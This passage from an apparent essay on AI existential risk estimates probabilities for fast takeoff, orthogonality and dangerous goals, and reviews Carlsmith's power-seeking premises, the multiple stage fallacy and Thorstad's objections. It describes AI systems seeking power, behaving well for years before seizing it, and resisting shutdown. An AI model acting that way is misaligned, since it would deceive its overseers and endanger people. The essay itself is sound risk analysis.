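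The reply still succeeds, as one of Müller and Cannon's own examples helps to show. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle. The general gives up the battle to win the war, which takes general intelligence but doesn't require her to ask whether the war is worth winning. A fast takeoff requires the same flexibility, since an AI researcher has to notice when an experiment addresses the wrong question, but it doesn't require any willingness to give up a final goal. Both claims can therefore be true of one system unless reflection would itself lead to better goals, which returns us to the argument from moral truth.

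The objection is still a useful warning when combining the two credences. A person may be almost certain that a narrow planning program could have any goal, but less certain that a system general enough to do AI research could. The calculation should use the credence about the more general system.

### Three people's numbers

The probability that both claims are true is

P(takeoff and orthogonality) = P(takeoff) × P(orthogonality | takeoff).

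Suppose AI comes to do nearly all AI research. Here, "takeoff" means that AI goes far beyond the best human researchers within two years of matching them, and "orthogonality" means only that a superintelligence could have final goals dangerous to people. The risk argument also requires that the system actually have such goals, so the table includes that as a third input. The three people in the table are imaginary.

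| | Sceptic | Undecided | Believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Orthogonality, given takeoff | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Both claims | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Dangerous goals, given both claims | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Takeoff with dangerous goals | 0.002 | 0.057 | 0.63 |

For all three, the credence in both claims together is only a little below the credence in a fast takeoff, because none of them has much doubt about orthogonality.

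To see which input matters most to each person's result, we can replace one estimate at a time with the undecided person's. The sceptic's result rises sixfold, to 0.012, when we replace her figure for takeoff. It rises fourfold when we replace her figure for dangerous goals, and by less than a fifth when we replace the one for orthogonality. The believer's result falls from 0.63 to 0.24 with the undecided person's figure for takeoff, and to 0.16 with the figure for dangerous goals. So the sceptic's result would change most in response to an argument about growth, and the believer's in response to an argument about training.

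The undecided person's result would fall the most, to just under 0.01, if she adopted the sceptic's figure for takeoff, and rise the most, to 0.23, if she adopted the believer's figure for dangerous goals. Orthogonality greatly affects the result only for someone who seriously doubts it. If the believer gave it 0.1 and kept her other numbers, her result would drop to 0.06.

### When the claims depend on each other

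How fast software improves and which minds are possible seem to have little to do with each other, so treating takeoff and weak orthogonality as independent introduces little error. Independence is a worse assumption for takeoff and the goals of real systems, because a fast takeoff would give developers less time to find and correct bad goals.

Suppose the undecided person gives dangerous goals a probability of 0.2 after a fast takeoff and 0.05 after a slow one. Her overall probability of dangerous goals is then

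0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.095.

If she multiplied this average by her 0.3 for takeoff, she would get about 0.03. The right answer is 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06, which is twice as much. (Orthogonality would scale both figures equally, so we can leave it out.)

Claims can also be linked through the people who make them. Yudkowsky has long predicted both an abrupt takeoff and great difficulty in giving AI good goals. An abrupt takeoff would be a reason to trust his other prediction more, even if the two outcomes had no common cause.

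### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known attempt to estimate the probability of a whole risk argument by multiplying the probabilities of its premises. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion, and that make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith assigned a probability to each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true, with 2070 as the deadline.

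Others have since assigned their own probabilities to the same premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports the median answers of a group of superforecasters in May 2023. Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares gave quick estimates in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Premise, given those above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Soares |
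|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all people have permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 95% |
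| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 69% |

Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to over 10%.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls this way of estimating probabilities the "multiple stage fallacy". In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six things that Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. Once Trump had done four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would manage the last two, while prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

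Yudkowsky argues that people overlook other routes, avoid extreme probabilities, and don't change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded.

This last mistake can be enormous. Suppose that Trump was either a strong candidate, with a 90% chance at each stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance, and that both were equally likely. Each stage, considered alone, then had a 50% chance, but the chance of passing all six was

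0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.27,

not 0.016. His early successes would have shown that he was probably the strong kind.

Soares makes the same complaint about Carlsmith. If someone tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, the product drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is in between. The same habit can also produce alarming numbers. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. Someone who gives these conditions 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival.

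Carlsmith replies that some claims do have many parts. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities. A good breakdown follows the real structure of the claim, and a hidden factor that links several steps, such as Trump's skill as a campaigner, should be its own premise. He doubts that humanity needs all three conditions in the survival argument, since a competent effort might succeed in less than twenty years.

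Carlsmith also tried a three-premise version of his argument and again got about 5%. This counts against the idea that the number of steps produced his result, although he was already used to the first answer. Soares got 77% with the three premises and 69% with the six, and suspected that he had partly fallen into the trap. The superforecasters gave 1% when asked directly about all six premises together, five times the product of their medians. Some of that gap may arise because the product of medians isn't generally the median of the products.

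When an argument isn't broken into steps, a vivid story can keep readers from noticing the weakest one. Thorstad quotes a story from Stuart Russell in which someone asks a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has given tumours to every living person so that it can run medical trials. The system has read all of medicine, yet it takes the request more literally than any doctor would. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) put the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which refused on the grounds that the aim was to save lives. A model's stated refusal is weak evidence about what a far more powerful system would do, but it shows that the story needs an argument for why the system would take the request so literally.

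Bostrom's book also has hidden steps. In a discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith describes the book's argument as a chain from superintelligence through a fast takeoff, a decisive advantage and misaligned goals to disaster. He says the book attaches no probabilities to this chain, so readers can't tell how likely Bostrom thinks the disaster is.

Practising forecasters mostly agree with Carlsmith on method. According to Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future*, they routinely break hard questions into smaller ones, and niplav (2024) argues that multiplying conditional steps works surprisingly well despite the good arguments against it. Breaking up the question also shows where people disagree, which the single figures of 1% and 5% would have hidden. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about how hard it is to build safe systems,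 but their total is far lower, mainly because they expect people to contain the damage.

Yudkowsky's warning works best as a check on each number. It seems to apply well to Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises, because a world that had failed to prevent rogue AI from doing a trillion dollars of damage would probably be bad at preventing worse damage. Carlsmith told Soares that he was thinking of revising the fifth premise for this reason.

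### If takeoff is slow

El Louadi calls the intelligence explosion the "foundational premise" of the case for existential risk. But Carlsmith says he doesn't consider a sudden takeoff essential, and none of his six premises mentions an intelligence explosion. Developers could make steady progress for decades and still build systems that plan well and seek power.

Speed still affects whether people could stop such systems. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of public debates about AI risk, reports sceptics' argument that without a fast takeoff, society has time to observe, debate and respond. Carlsmith partly agrees. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and frightening AI failures could lead to recalls, laws or international bans. But careful companies may lose out to reckless ones, and a system with bad goals may behave well for years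 after its release, until seizing power is worth the risk.

Soares expects people to waste any warning. He notes that Covid-19 did about ten trillion dollars of damage, and he saw no sign that governments would stop risky research on viruses. Carlsmith asked him to imagine that a rogue AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control. Soares agreed that this might change minds, but he thinks AI would pass too quickly from being able to do that much harm to being able to kill everyone. So they disagree about warnings partly because they disagree about how fast takeoff would be.

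How much of the risk remains without a fast takeoff depends on where a person starts. Suppose that a system with dangerous goals has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe after a fast takeoff and a 10% chance after a slow one. The undecided person's total risk is then

0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.034.

If she became certain that takeoff would be slow, it would fall to 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, about a seventh of its current value. Suppose the sceptic's credence in dangerous goals after a slow takeoff is 0.03. Her total is then about 0.004, and ruling out a fast takeoff would lower it only to 0.003, because she already expected a slow one. Someone who has never believed in an intelligence explosion can't dismiss the remaining risk by arguing that one won't happen.

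Thorstad would object to the 10%, because he thinks Bostrom and Yudkowsky's risk argument relies heavily on the takeoff premise. Without an intelligence explosion, defenders have to show that ordinary powers such as hacking, money, persuasion and access to weapons are enough to destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Thorstad points out that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of that.

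This is a strong objection to any confident estimate of the risk under a slow takeoff. It is weaker when applied to lesser disasters, which could still kill millions of people. Thorstad adds that if the threat is also distant, today's safety research may be useless by the time it matters, and later generations may be better placed to handle the problem. That point applies only to some slow takeoffs, since a ten-year takeoff could already have begun.

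### If intelligence excludes only some goals

In his newer paper, Thorstad asks what the argument must assume about goals if it doesn't assume an intelligence explosion. An agent won't necessarily seize power just because power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned in a sense, but not dangerous. The argument needs what he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue things like power far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

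Some researchers have tried to support such a claim mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues studied simple decision problems in which being switched off leads to one outcome and staying on leads to many. The agent does better by staying on for most ways of shuffling its rewards among the outcomes. Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose Dreamland, and developers could make them safe by offering it. If a sensible agent would turn Dreamland down, the number of available outcomes is a poor guide to what it will do.

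Thorstad is right that neither orthogonality nor the usefulness of power makes a takeover likely. But the bank example shows only that decent values restrain an agent. It doesn't show that AI systems will have such values, and GPT-4o began giving malicious advice after a little training on insecure code.

The case for concern can also rest on a much weaker claim than Bostrom's thesis. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the case requires the assumption that superintelligence does not imply benevolence, which could be true even if intelligence ruled out most goals. Müller and Cannon reject the standard argument but still think that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly. Häggström thinks the possibility of binding moral truths lowers the risk but does not remove it, and in 2021 he put the risk of an AI-related existential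 catastrophe within a hundred years at roughly 10%.

How much the risk would fall depends on which goals intelligence excludes, not on how many. Suppose the undecided person's 0.2 for dangerous goals consists of 0.01 for strange goals, such as caring only about paperclips or sand, and 0.19 for goals that training might plausibly instil, such as getting high scores or increasing a company's profits at any cost. A proof that no superintelligence could have the strange goals would exclude countless goals but lower her figure only to 0.19, while a proof that none could have the second kind would exclude far fewer and lower it to 0.01.
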